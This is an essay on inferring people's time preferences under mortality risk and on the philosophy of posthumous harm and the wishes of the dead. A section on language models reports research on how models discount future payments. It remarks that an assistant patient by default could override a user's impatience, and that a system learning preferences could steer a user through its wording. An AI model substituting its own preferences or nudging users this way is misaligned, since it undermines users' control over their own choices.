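The calculation is sensitive to careless answers. If Dora overstates V by £5 and understates L by £5, b comes out at 0.31, but if she makes the opposite errors, it comes out at 0.07. Asking about several sums would help, and so would asking her directly how likely she thinks she is to survive.

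The question about certain survival is the hardest because it asks someone who is ill to imagine being safe. A real change in the odds, such as the arrival of HIV treatment in Malawi, removes the need to imagine this. But it can also change a person's income and energy, so the system should account for those changes. If a woman becomes patient as her risk falls, much of her impatience was probably a response to danger. If she stays impatient, the result is less informative, because she may really prefer the present or may not have adjusted to the lower risk.

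A person's other values offer further evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people want many things only as a means to others, and that a system can use these links to predict wants it has never observed. An outcome's value is then its value for its own sake plus the value of its effects on other outcomes. Suppose catching flu would be worth −50 to a woman, and a vaccine lowers her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. The vaccine is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 to her, or nothing if she is already immune. An ordinary utility function would include the 10 but not the reason for it, so it could not be used to predict how the vaccine's value to her changes when she becomes immune.

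Early money can work like the vaccine. Perhaps Bella wants £100 now because she hopes to settle her son's school fees before she dies. If the system has this information, it can predict that she will wait once she is safe, even with no record of her choices in safety. If the fees are due this month, it could instead predict that she will still want the money now.

### How language models treat a user's time horizon

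People already ask language models for advice on choosing between money now and money later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and one in four weeks, and asked at which choice they would switch to the later payment. In different runs, the researchers told the model to be future-oriented, to be present-oriented, or to answer as a particular kind of person. They then converted the answers into discount factors.

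A model that followed the instructions perfectly would have had a factor of 0.62 when present-oriented and 0.95 when future-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, and several models gave the same answer every time. The two models that came close also chose earlier payments when told to imagine living through a national disaster. But the disaster prompt mentioned scarce resources as well as an uncertain future, so the result doesn't show whether they were responding to danger or to a need for cash.

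None of the twelve models adapted when told that the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States. When told to act as an AI, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini made patient choices. An assistant that is patient by default could replace a user's impatience with its own patience without anyone deciding that it should. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

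Later work looks inside smaller models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a stable time preference when the question gave no time horizon, even if the order of the options changed. When the question gave an explicit deadline, the model's choices fell far short of the 90 per cent that the researchers required for coherent reasoning. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) identifies a pattern in Qwen3's internal activity that separated short-term from long-term answers. Adding or subtracting this pattern also shifted the model's advice to users choosing between some dollars now and more later, although the researchers had not used such questions to find the pattern.

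The users in that experiment stated only two amounts and a delay, so Bella and Anna would have typed the same words. However good the model is, it can give them different advice only if it has information about their health and their reasons, either beforehand or from their answers to follow-up questions.

### A patient who stays impatient after the cure

Suppose a woman's illness left her a 0.6 chance of surviving the year and, like Bella, she valued the later £150 at £90. A treatment has now cured her, and her doctors put her chance of surviving the year close to 1, but she still takes the £100 whenever she has the choice. Should the system that manages her money keep taking the £100 for her?

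The system should first check the facts. She may not believe her doctors, or she may need cash for rent. She may also never have believed that her chance of survival was 0.6. If she privately put it at 0.9, her δ was about 0.67, and the cure raises the value of the £150 only to £100. She would then be indifferent, and her behaviour would need no further explanation. Suppose the system has ruled all this out. She knows she is safe, trusts the payer and has no urgent bills, but still prefers the £100.

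One position is that impatience resting on a belief about survival should go when the belief goes. Someone who wanted early money only because she expected to miss the later payment has no reason to prefer it once she expects to live. de Font-Reaulx raises a similar case, a man who smokes only because he wrongly thinks smoking is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke or act on what he would want if he knew the truth. The position also has a practical advantage, because if a system stores survival odds separately from values, its advice improves as soon as the odds do. A discount fixed in its utility function would keep reflecting the old danger in every later decision.

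This works well for someone who hasn't heard that she is cured, but the patient has heard and no longer has a false belief to correct. A defender could answer that her impatience is a habit that has continued after the reason for it ended, like hoarding food years after a famine. That may be true, but the history of a preference doesn't prove that it is only a habit. To override her on this ground, the system would need evidence that she herself sees her haste as a mistake.

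A taste shaped by danger may still be her own. All tastes have causes, and many good ones come from hardship. Someone who nearly died may have learned to enjoy this summer instead of saving for the next ten, and may be glad of it. On this view the system should take the £100, just as it would for Anna, whose impatience also has causes, though nobody asks about them.

One objection is that this would justify any effect hardship has on people's preferences. A woman who learned during her illness to expect little for herself might keep refusing comforts she could now enjoy. A plausible reply is to ask whether she stands by the preference once she understands where it came from. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If the patient likewise takes the £100 and regrets it each time, her choices are poor evidence of what she values, but if she is content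 with them, the case for correcting her is weak.

On a more sceptical view, there is no fact about her values to discover beyond how she would want to be modelled. Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans are not agents* suggests this with the case of a man who doesn't want to live past a hundred, but every year wants to live until the next. Following the yearly wish would keep him alive indefinitely, against his long-term wish, and he has no settled view on which to follow. He is about to meet one of two philosophers, one who favours the long-term wish and one who favours the yearly one. Whichever he meets first will persuade him for good, so whoever arranges the meeting decides what he will prefer.

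The patient may be in the same situation. She may decide that her haste is left over from the illness if she first talks to a pension adviser, or that it is wisdom if she first talks to a friend from the ward. A system that helps her while it learns her preferences will have many chances to influence her decision, including through the way it words its questions.

But the lack of a settled answer in one case doesn't show that there are no facts about anybody's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't show this either, only that behaviour fails to reveal people's values. What people say, what they regret and how they explain themselves are further evidence. The position also leads to a regress, because how the patient would want to be modelled is itself a preference, which a system would have to infer from evidence with the same gaps. And if the answer is whatever she ends up endorsing,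 the position alone gives no reason for the system not to steer her towards the answer that is easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong's case requires a meeting with at least one of the philosophers, but real systems usually have more neutral options. The system here could tell the patient that her impatience may date from her illness, and that each early payment means £50 less in a year. It could let her choose whom to consult, and ask her again some weeks later in different words. If her answers agree, the system should follow them, even if she takes the £100 now. She is well informed, the money is hers, and neither the origin of her preference nor doubts about hidden facts give the system a better guide than her considered view. If her answers change with the wording, it could split the money, taking £50 now and £75 in a year, and ask again when the second payment arrives.

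Sometimes the system cannot ask her and has only the choices she made while she was ill. It then has to estimate the probability p that she resembles Bella rather than Anna. Waiting for £150 is worth 150p + 90(1 − p) to her on average, which exceeds £100 if p is above one in six. If the later payment were only £110, waiting would be worth 110p + 66(1 − p), and the system should wait only if p is above about 0.77.

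## Whether events after death can benefit or harm the person who died

Unlike a woman who recovers from an illness, a woman who has died cannot say whether her earlier wishes still stand. Philosophers disagree about whether she can still benefit or be harmed by how those wishes turn out. In the earlier example, a clerk loses a mother's will after her death, so her house goes to a cousin she disliked instead of her daughter. The daughter is worse off as a result, and the question is whether the mother is too.

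In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2025) suspects that most people would say no. Heathwood assumes that there is no afterlife and that people stop existing when they die, since otherwise the mother might find out about the clerk's mistake and be upset by it. The question is separate from whether death itself is bad. Someone can believe that dying at 40 is a misfortune because it takes away good years, and still deny that anything can harm a person afterwards.

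Some philosophers use "harm" to mean leaving a person worse off than she was before. In that sense, the clerk's mistake may by definition not harm the dead woman, because she has no present condition to compare with her earlier one. The more interesting question is whether the mistake makes her life worse for her than it would otherwise have been.

### What each theory of well-being implies

According to hedonism, only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves. Nothing that happens after the mother's death can change how much pleasure or pain she had, so the lost will cannot harm her. Fred Feldman's variant lets the value of a pleasure depend on whether the thing enjoyed is real. If the mother spent happy evenings picturing her daughter in the house, those evenings were worth less on this view because the daughter never got it.

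The desire theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes better the more her desires are fulfilled, whether or not she learns of it. If a mother wanted her daughter to have her house, and a clerk's mistake after the mother's death kept the daughter from getting it, then the mistake makes the mother's life worse under this theory, unless the theory excludes desires of this kind.

According to objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, so whether events after death can benefit or harm someone depends on what is on the list. These lists commonly include knowledge as good and false belief as bad. In Heathwood's example, the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar the following year. If Tarantino doesn't win, Walken's life contained one more false belief. Barbara Baum Levenbook, in *Welfare and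 Harm After Death* (2013), makes a more serious case for including degradation. Sexual abuse degrades a woman in a coma even though she feels nothing, and Levenbook argues that abusing a corpse likewise degrades the person who died. Critics of such lists reply that nothing can be good or bad for a person if she would not care about it even when rational and well informed.

Philosophers disagree about theories of well-being, so these implications don't settle the question. Their views about the dead also influence which theory they accept. Mark Overvold, for example, found it hard to see how anything after a person's death could serve her interests, and designed a desire theory that ignores such events. Most of the debate therefore starts from particular cases.

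### From secret betrayals to lost wills

Boonin (2019), in *Dead Wrong*, gives a book-length defence of posthumous harm. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. An event can harm a person without ever affecting her experience.
2. What harms her in such cases is the frustration of a desire.
3. Events after a person's death can frustrate desires she had.
4. Therefore, events after a person's death can harm her.

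Boonin opens with the painter Clyfford Still, who worked for most of his life to have his art kept together in a single museum. He got his wish about thirty years after he died, and Boonin thinks this was good for Still.

The standard cases of harm that nobody feels come from Joel Feinberg and Thomas Nagel. Feinberg imagines that somebody spreads lies about him among people whose good opinion he values, and that he never finds out. He thinks the lies injure him, because he wants a good reputation for its own sake, and not only to avoid embarrassment or loss of income. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that a man who never hears about the lies could still suffer from them, for instance if his invitations stop. Nagel's example rules out such suffering. A man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and secretly despise him, but he never suffers as a result. If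 "what you don't know can't hurt you", none of this is a misfortune for him.

In *David Boonin*, a review of Boonin's book, Timmerman (2022) describes a sharper comparison that Boonin makes between two men. Bob and Rob have exactly the same experiences, but Bob's partner secretly cheats on him and Rob's partner is faithful. Boonin expects most readers to think Rob has the better life. Robert Nozick's experience machine supports a similar judgement. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, yet many think the same experiences would be worth more in a real life. Some surveys cast doubt on this judgement because they found people willing to stay in the machine. Boonin replies that the survey questions told people that leaving would wipe their memory, which gave them a separate reason to stay.

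The main objection is that something can be good or bad for a person only if it affects her experience. Shelly Kagan asks how anything could benefit a person if it never "touches" her. James Stacey Taylor defends hedonism in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) and calls his position "full-blooded Epicureanism". He denies that later events can harm or even wrong the dead. Other philosophers agree with Boonin that if harm without experience is possible, so is posthumous harm. But they consider posthumous harm absurd, so they conclude that harm without experience is impossible.

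The same logic can be used to accept harm after death or to deny harm without experience, so the choice depends on which judgement is more secure. Denying harm without experience is harder to accept, because it implies that a betrayal does not harm Nagel's man as long as his friends hide it perfectly. But a convinced hedonist will accept that implication. Timmerman concludes that Boonin's argument will mainly persuade people who already share his view of cases like Bob's.

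People who agree that Carol harms Bob may disagree about why. Boonin thinks she harms him by frustrating his desire for a faithful partner. The harm may instead be that Bob has a false belief, or that he lacks an honest relationship, which could be good for people whether or not they want one. Boonin argues against these alternatives, but Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, notes that Boonin doesn't need to reject them to reach his conclusion, because an objective-list theory can also allow posthumous harm. It can do so only if the list includes something that events after death can damage, such as a good name. Carol may also wrong Bob just by breaking her promise, whether or not she harms him.

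### Parfit's stranger

Many frustrated desires don't seem to harm anybody. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting them to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, the recovery benefits Parfit as well as the stranger, which he finds implausible. He suggests that a desire theory should count only desires about a person's own life.

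It isn't obvious which desires these are. A wish about one's own funeral seems to qualify. The mother's wish is about what happens to her daughter, but also about her own house and her role as a parent. Boonin counts a desire if its object is "relevant" to the person's life, and tries to explain what makes it relevant. Another approach counts only a person's aims, not all her desires. The mother's wish would then count, because she made a will so that her daughter would get the house, but Parfit's wish that the stranger recover would not, because he did nothing to bring it about.

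Overvold's much stricter rule counts a desire only if the desired event requires the person to exist when it happens, which excludes every desire about the time after death. Taken literally, it also excludes a living person's desire for a good reputation, because people can think well of somebody who no longer exists. Feinberg wanted a good reputation as such. Overvold could reply that what matters is being well thought of while alive, but his rule gives no independent reason to ignore the part of Feinberg's desire that extends beyond his death.

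According to Kultgen, Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that the restrictions needed to make a desire theory plausible also rule out posthumous harm. Portmore objects that nobody has explained which desires concern one's own life in a way that includes desires for fame after death. His more serious objection is that the theory should count only desires whose fulfilment does not depend on the future, because otherwise it would have to count desires that people later give up, such as a child's plans for middle age.

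A defender can answer that losing a desire by dying differs from changing one's mind. Parfit noted that people want some things only if they will still want them when the time comes, and want others regardless. A mother who wants her daughter to inherit does not want this only if she still wants it after she is dead. But this answer is incomplete. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, argues that Boonin's treatment of abandoned desires solves only one of two versions of the problem.

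Portmore's argument is also aimed specifically at desire theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among philosophers who link well-being to accomplishing one's goals. Such a theory could still allow posthumous harm, because a goal can fail after the person who worked towards it has died.

### Nobody left to harm

Bob is alive when Carol betrays him, so his case doesn't show that anything can harm the dead. A critic can accept that people can be harmed in ways they never feel and still hold that the victim has to exist.

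This objection goes back to Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us. Part of his argument relies on the hedonist claim that everything good or bad lies in sensation, which the dead lack. A desire theorist rejects that claim. But Epicurus also observed that a person and her death are never present together. The same is true of events after her death, since they happen only once she no longer exists.

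A company that dumps toxic waste near a house can harm a child born there two years later. Heathwood therefore requires the victim to exist when the bad condition occurs, but not necessarily when its cause does. The child meets this requirement because he exists when he is ill, but the mother doesn't because she no longer exists when the house goes to the cousin.

Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, describes a puzzle about timing. If the lost will harms the mother, it must harm her at some time. If it harms her while she is alive, the clerk's mistake seems to affect the past. If it harms her at any other time, it harms somebody who doesn't exist. Neither seems possible, so the lost will apparently can't harm her at all.

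On the other hand, the exact moment of death can seem too unimportant to make such a difference. Jeff McMahan describes a man on holiday on a remote island whose life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news won't reach the island until Monday, and a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would be any different if the collapse had come shortly after his death.

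### Harm to the living woman

The most common answer to the puzzle is that the lost will harms the mother as she was when alive. Hauskeller (2017) traces this answer to George Pitcher's article "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), which distinguishes the "ante-mortem person", who was once alive, from the "post-mortem person", who is dead. On Pitcher's account, only the ante-mortem person is harmed, and she is harmed while she has the desire. Feinberg also adopted this answer. He had earlier suggested that a person's interests outlive her and are the real victims, but came to think that this treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

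Suppose the mother makes her will in March and dies in June, and the clerk loses the will in July. If his mistake harms her in March, it may seem to act backwards in time.

Defenders reply that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. In Heathwood's example, a smoker called Mia announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, even though the later one has no effect on today's cigarette or on her lungs today. Similarly, the clerk makes it true that the desire the mother had in March would never be fulfilled, without changing anything in her mind or body in March. According to the desire theory, having such a desire is itself bad for her, so nothing else has to happen in March for her to be harmed.

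Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true, but asks for an argument that harm works the same way. Heathwood's reply is convincing if the desire theory is correct. If the harm is just having a desire that goes unfulfilled, nothing in July has to cause the harm in March.

Boonin supports the same point by comparing posthumous harm with harm at a distance. Carol's betrayal harms Bob immediately even if she is on the other side of the world, and no physical cause can act instantly over a distance. Boonin argues that posthumous harm likewise doesn't require a cause that acts backward in time. Timmerman finds the parallel flawless but suspects that it is better evidence against desire theories than for posthumous harm. Hedonists can give that response, but anyone who agrees that Carol harms Bob by frustrating his desire cannot.

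Joan Callahan raised a different worry, that the clerk would be to blame in March, before he had done anything wrong. But blame can begin in July even if the harm falls earlier. Another possible problem is that the future may not be settled in March, in which case nothing about the house is true then. It would become true only in July that the mother's desire had been frustrated, but this still wouldn't involve backward causation. Boonin argues that his account works whichever view of time is correct. Chan notes a surprising consequence. If the account is compatible with presentism, the view that only present things exist, people can wrong somebody who does not exist in any sense.

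Backward causation is therefore not a serious problem for Pitcher's answer. But his answer also implies that March went worse for the mother than she knew, which is harder to accept. David Velleman objects that people think of well-being at a given time as a fact about that time alone. If a man's childhood hopes come true at 50, people don't conclude that his childhood was less miserable than it seemed.

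Dating the harm to July would avoid this, but it would place the harm at a time when the mother doesn't exist. It would also give strange results for desires about the past. Heathwood describes a new baseball fan who wants the Los Angeles Dodgers to have won the World Series in 2018, which they did not. If a harm occurs when the desired event would have happened, she was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

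A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2013) makes the dates Pitcher assigns to such harms easier to accept. On its account, dating a harm only identifies which stage of a person's life receives it, and the natural candidate is the stage that had the desire. The claim about March then means that the woman who made the will lost something she wanted, not that she felt any worse that month.

### Harm without a date

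Perhaps the lost will harms the mother at no particular time. Nagel suggested that the good and bad things that befall a person need not have a definite place in time, even though the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death (revised July 2026) explains how this could work for the harm of dying. We judge whether an event is bad for someone overall by comparing her whole life with the life she would have had without that event. If it is true that the event made her life worse, it is true at all times, just as it is always true that 6 is less than 7.

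The same comparison works for the lost will. Suppose the mother's life would have been worth 100 if her daughter had inherited the house, and is worth 95 because the daughter did not. The clerk's mistake has a value of 95 − 100 = −5 for the mother. This is a difference between the values of two whole lives, so it has no particular time, just as there is no particular time at which one book is longer than another.

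Heathwood objects that some harms clearly have dates. A headache is bad for a person while it hurts, and ridicule seems bad for a living victim while it is happening. If only harms after death lack a date, the exception looks invented to solve the puzzle.

This objection doesn't affect the comparison between whole lives, but something in the mother's life still has to account for the missing 5 units. For a desire theorist, that is the unfulfilled desire she had while she was alive. The answer without a date is therefore compatible with Pitcher's, because the loss to her life as a whole needs no date even if the desire behind it has one.

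An objective-list theorist has more trouble saying when the harm occurs. Suppose people ridicule a dead man who never cared what others thought of him. He had no desire that would connect the harm to any part of his life. The theorist may have to say that the harm has no date, and Heathwood's objection then applies in full.

### Harm after death

A few philosophers think the harm occurs after death, when the event happens. Some of them propose a subject who still exists then and can be harmed. Daniel Sperling describes a "Human Subject" that has no physical existence but always exists. Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue as abstract objects after they die. It is unclear how a person could turn into an abstract object, or how anything could be good or bad for an object with no consciousness.

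In *Value after death*, Frugé (2022) now prefers a different view, that a person's well-being can outlast the person. He compares well-being to a musical work whose composer writes a rule for turning the temperatures of various cities over 500 years into notes, and dies as soon as she finishes the rule. The piece keeps growing for centuries. Frugé suggests that people also create their well-being, through what they value, and that it too can change after they die.

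One of Frugé's arguments extends McMahan's example. Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is on an island holiday while a life's work falls apart at home. Funding disappears on Friday and contracts collapse over the weekend. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, who has heard none of the news, and on Monday regulators ban the remaining products. Frugé argues that it would be arbitrary to say the harm stopped on Sunday, since Aggie was no more aware of Friday's losses than of Monday's, and that the simplest description is that Aggie suffers harm from Friday to Monday and so has a level of well-being while dead.

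The example is good evidence that Monday's losses matter if Friday's do, but not that they harm Aggie *on* Monday. On Pitcher's account, every loss from Friday to Monday frustrates the same long-standing desire and harms Aggie during the years when Aggie had it. This account treats the days alike without requiring a dead person to be doing well or badly.

Frugé also argues that death would lose its lasting importance if the value of a life disappeared when the life ended. He imagines Dethora, who dies at 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90. A cure would have given her another 20 years and a total of 130. After the age of 100, when she would have died anyway, both her actual life and the longer one are over. If no value remains, Frugé argues, both are then worth nothing, so her early death is no longer bad for her. He compares the two lives to cups that once held different amounts of water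 and are now both dry.

But one cup still *held* more than the other, and the comparison between Dethora's lives can work the same way. Her actual life contained 40 fewer units than it would have with the cure, and this is true even if nobody still has those units. Frugé replies that a truth about the past doesn't make the value matter for Dethora now. His opponents can accept this, since they care about how her life went for her rather than how things are for her now.

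The comparison with art also doesn't resolve the main difficulty. A piece of music can get better after its composer dies because listeners can still hear it. But well-being is supposed to be good *for* someone, and on Frugé's preferred view that person no longer exists after death.

### A thousand years of insults

Kultgen rejects posthumous harm for a reason that doesn't depend on its timing. In one example, Rosa lives happily to 100 and achieves everything she set out to do. She has only one desire about the time after her death, a weak one, that people say only good things about her. But her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and start a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years.

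Suppose that each day of Rosa's life was worth 1 and each day of insults subtracts 0.1. Her 100 years are worth 36,500, so the insults take 365,000 days, or 1,000 years, to cancel them out. After that, she has had a life not worth living, although every day of it was good. Pitcher's answer to the timing puzzle doesn't help, because it implies that Rosa's life stops being worth living as soon as she forms the desire. Kultgen thinks that nobody on their deathbed could reasonably fear such an outcome, and concludes that posthumous harm is impossible.

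A defender might say that a desire can be frustrated only once, so only the cult's first insult harms Rosa. Kultgen responds with an example of two men who never learn that their partners are unfaithful. One man's partner only kisses someone once, while the other's is unfaithful fifty times in five years. If people can be harmed by things they never experience, the second man surely suffers more harm.

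However, a harm can keep increasing and still have a limit. At worst, a desire goes completely unfulfilled, and Rosa's desire was weak. A thousand of the cult's insults would harm her more than one, but if she would have given up no more than a week of happy life to have her desire fully met, no number of insults could harm her by more than the value of that week.

Kultgen asks why later insults should count for less when they are no different from earlier ones. On the view that they do count for less, the harm of each insult isn't fixed, because it depends on how far the desire as a whole goes unmet. The same limit would apply to weak desires of the living, so it isn't a special rule for the dead. But Kultgen takes it to be uncontroversial that harms simply add together, and this view requires giving up that idea.

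Ben Bramble makes a similar argument about benefits. He argues that if later events can benefit the dead, Van Gogh's fame must have made his life much better than it seemed, yet his life was clearly unhappy. But Van Gogh may have wanted success mainly during his lifetime, in which case later fame did not give him what he wanted. A desire theorist who also counts pain can also accept that the fame improved his life a little but that his life was still sad.

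### Wrongs without harm

Many people who doubt that the dead can be harmed still think it is wrong to slander them or to break a deathbed promise. Nagel calls breaking such a promise "an injury to the dead man". If that injury best explains why breaking the promise is wrong, then its wrongness is evidence that events after death can harm the person who died.

But the explanation may instead be that the clerk violated the mother's right to decide who gets her property, or failed in a duty he accepted when he took charge of the will. Ernest Partridge held that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Anyone who thinks a victim must exist to be harmed might object that she must also exist to have her rights violated. Taylor draws that conclusion and rejects both posthumous harm and posthumous violations of rights. However, a right the mother acquired while alive, like the desire in Pitcher's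 account, could still belong to the living woman even if someone violates it after her death.

Whether the clerk harmed the mother therefore doesn't settle how others should treat her wishes. A hedonist can agree that the clerk should search for the will, because the daughter needs somewhere to live and living people want to rely on their wills. If the daughter were also dead and nobody else would ever know, those reasons would disappear, but a desire theorist who accepts posthumous harm would still have a reason to carry out the mother's wishes for her sake.

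## Which wishes about the time after death should count, and for how much

Wishes about the time after death might count even if nothing can harm the dead. That leaves open which of people's many different wishes should count, and how much weight those should have against the wishes of the living.

### Reasons that do not rely on harm

Suppose a thief steals a novelist's manuscript from her publisher. Returning it would restore her chance of becoming a published novelist, whether it turns up the day before her death or the day after. Stemplowska uses a case like this in *Duties to the Dead* to argue that people can still reduce an injustice after its victim has died. On this account, justice requires fair opportunities for people to fulfil their preferences, because each person has to decide for herself what is worth caring about. Many people care as much about what they leave behind as about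 their own comfort, so it would be arbitrary to count only preferences about themselves. Publishing the dead novelist's book gives her back part of what the thief took, even if it doesn't make her better off.

A critic might reply that we consult people so that they can run their own lives, and that the dead have no lives left to run. Stemplowska discusses a related objection about consent. If vandals spoil a fence that a man is painting in the local park, a stranger shouldn't repair it while the man sleeps but should ask him first, because he may want to do it himself. Nobody can ask the dead. Stemplowska answers that we ask the living because they can change their minds, and that the dead keep the goals they died with because they can't. This answer is convincing when a person's goals were clear. Stemplowska accepts that it becomes less convincing as the world changes and it gets harder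 to say what the person would have wanted.

Another argument compares time with space. A man can want his brother on another continent to be safe, even if they will never be in contact again. If his preferences can extend to places where he isn't, it is not obvious why they can't also extend to the time after his death. The boundaries of a person are also vague. Philosophers disagree about how much of someone's memory and personality has to last for her to be the same person, and it would be strange if the weight of a wish depended on their answer.

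A comment on Austin Chen's post *What We Owe the Past* (2022) makes a similar point. A man agrees to mow a lawn as a favour to a friend who is out of town and will never find out whether he does. It is hard to see why his reason to mow it should depend on whether the friend dies tomorrow or in 40 years.

The absent friend still exists, though, so the outcome can be good or bad for him, and he could call to cancel the favour. A vague boundary can also matter, as when we treat adults and children differently even though no exact moment turns a child into an adult. These comparisons better support the narrower conclusion that a wish can still count when the person will never learn what happened.

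### Wishes given up before death

Stemplowska thinks some posthumous preferences don't count, such as those for racist projects and those that people have only because others treated them unjustly. Some other filters are harder to apply.

One filter removes desires that a person gave up while alive. Heathwood discusses Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he has lost interest by then, his old desire seems to give nobody a reason to take him. Derek Parfit held more generally that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Parfit's view may seem to rule out all posthumous preferences, since the dead don't care about anything.

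Luper replies in *Past Desires and the Dead* that this argument equivocates and that Parfit therefore need not accept its conclusion. The phrase "no longer care" is ambiguous, because it covers both people who change their minds and people who die still wanting the same thing, like the mother whose will was lost. Another comment on Chen's post suggests why the difference matters. Two people can agree to drop a promise between them, and someone who has changed her mind can release herself from her earlier plans, but nobody can give that release on the mother's behalf.

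A harder case is a desire that someone loses without rejecting it. Heathwood imagines that the boy forgets about roller coasters after a blow to the head. He never changed his mind, but it still seems right to ignore the old desire when he is 50. Suppose that at 60, a woman leaves her house to her daughter in her will. By 85 she has dementia, no longer recognises her daughter, and says that the house should go to a nurse. The nurse would get the house under a rule that always followed her latest wish, and the daughter would get it under a rule that followed the wish she had held longest. But the second rule might also give her a religious funeral even if she had left her faith after careful thought at 70.

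Stemplowska leaves open which of these rules is right, and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, argues that several positions on past preferences each create new problems. A better rule is to follow the latest wish the person formed while she could understand the decision. Under this rule, we would favour the daughter, respect the loss of faith and disregard the wish to ride the roller coaster, because the man can decide at 50 how to spend his birthday. If the woman said in advance which of her wishes should take priority in a conflict, that should usually settle the matter.

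Heathwood considers a different explanation, that ignoring the boy's old desire does harm him, but only in the past, and that past harms give no one a reason to act. Parfit imagined a patient who had a similar attitude to pain, and would rather have had ten hours of it yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. But if this explanation were right, the mother's wish would not count either. If the lost will harms her during her lifetime, as George Pitcher thought, that harm is also in the past by the time anyone could look for the will.

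### Wishes that depend on being alive

A woman books opera tickets for next season and dies before it starts. She wanted to hear the operas, so keeping her seat empty does nothing for her. If she also wanted the opera house to survive, other people can still fulfil that wish. Stemplowska points out that some wishes even require the person's death, such as Chopin's wish to have his heart buried in Warsaw.

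Parfit distinguishes desires we want fulfilled only if we still have them from desires we want fulfilled regardless. This seems to separate posthumous preferences from the boy's wish for a roller coaster ride, unless he insists at six that he should have the ride even if he no longer wants it at 50. H. E. Baber would count that desire. The University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that desire theorists have to reject Baber's view. A wish should therefore count only if the person wanted it to hold after her death and never gave it up.

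Sometimes nobody knows whether a wish was conditional. Stemplowska imagines a murderer who kills an activist before she can give money to a forest fund. If she wanted the trees, a donation by somebody else provides part of what she wanted, but it doesn't if she only wanted to be the one who gave. Many people want both and never say how much each matters to them. Stemplowska thinks that mistakes about such wishes usually do little harm. That is true if friends donate their own money, but not if the donation comes out of her children's inheritance. It would have helped to ask her, while she was alive, whether she would want the donation made even if she didn't live to see it.

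### Wishes based on false beliefs

A third comment on Chen's post concerns PlayPumps, water pumps that children drive by spinning a roundabout. A man vows at 20 to give money to them every month, then learns at 30 that they do more harm than good. He wanted to improve the world, so he should give the money to something better. If he had died at 25 and left money for the pumps, his trustees could reason the same way. Dorsey (2022), in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, likewise holds that preferences a person would revise if better informed do not affect her welfare.

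This filter becomes dangerous when survivors disagree with a person's whole outlook. *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis* (Dees, 2019) describes Antonio, who told his family all his life that he wanted to be buried intact. When he dies, his wife Claire lets doctors take his organs because she thinks he no longer has any interests and the organs can save others. Suppose Antonio had refused because he expected a bodily resurrection. If Claire could replace his wish with what he would have wanted had he shared her beliefs, survivors could set aside almost any religious wish. Stemplowska warns against this, arguing that a just society must leave room for projects that others find irrational.

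The donor saw the pumps as a means to an end and would have welcomed the evidence against them, whereas Antonio had probably heard every objection to his faith and kept it. Survivors should therefore correct a belief only if the person would have recognised it as a mistake. They should also ask who gains from the correction, because people may correct the preferences of the dead to suit themselves. For example, heirs have good reason to distrust their own conclusion that their grandfather would have left his money to them instead of a charity if he had been better informed.

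### Wishes about other people's lives

The philosopher Barry Lam notes in an essay on the Blog of the APA that if a dying man asks his wife never to remarry, the state doesn't enforce his wish, even if she promised to respect it. One reason to ignore all wishes about other people, given by Ronald Dworkin, is that popular people would otherwise get more than their share, because their welfare would count once for them and again for everyone who cares about them. But ignoring them all would also exclude a mother's wish that her daughter should have the house, and wishes for one's children are among the most important that people leave behind.

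A better approach is to distinguish wishes to give something from wishes to control someone. The daughter can refuse the house, but the husband's wish is fulfilled only if his widow gives up any marriage she might want. Stemplowska would like her daughters to talk to her every week when they are adults, but thinks they may have no duty to do so because such a duty would limit their autonomy. Another of Chen's readers proposes that, except for inheritance, the dead have at most the claims they would have if they were alive. Under this rule, a dead father cannot oblige his musician son to become an accountant, because he couldn't have done so when he was alive.

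Conditional gifts are harder to classify. A grandmother might leave her grandson money on the condition that he marries within her faith. He can refuse the money, but if the sum is large and he is poor, the offer may control him almost as much as a command would.

### When the dead outnumber the living

If wishes keep their full weight after death, the total weight of the dead grows with every generation. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom 7.96 billion were alive in 2022. That makes almost 14 dead people for every living one. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates only about 66 billion births, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion, which lowers the ratio to about seven to one.

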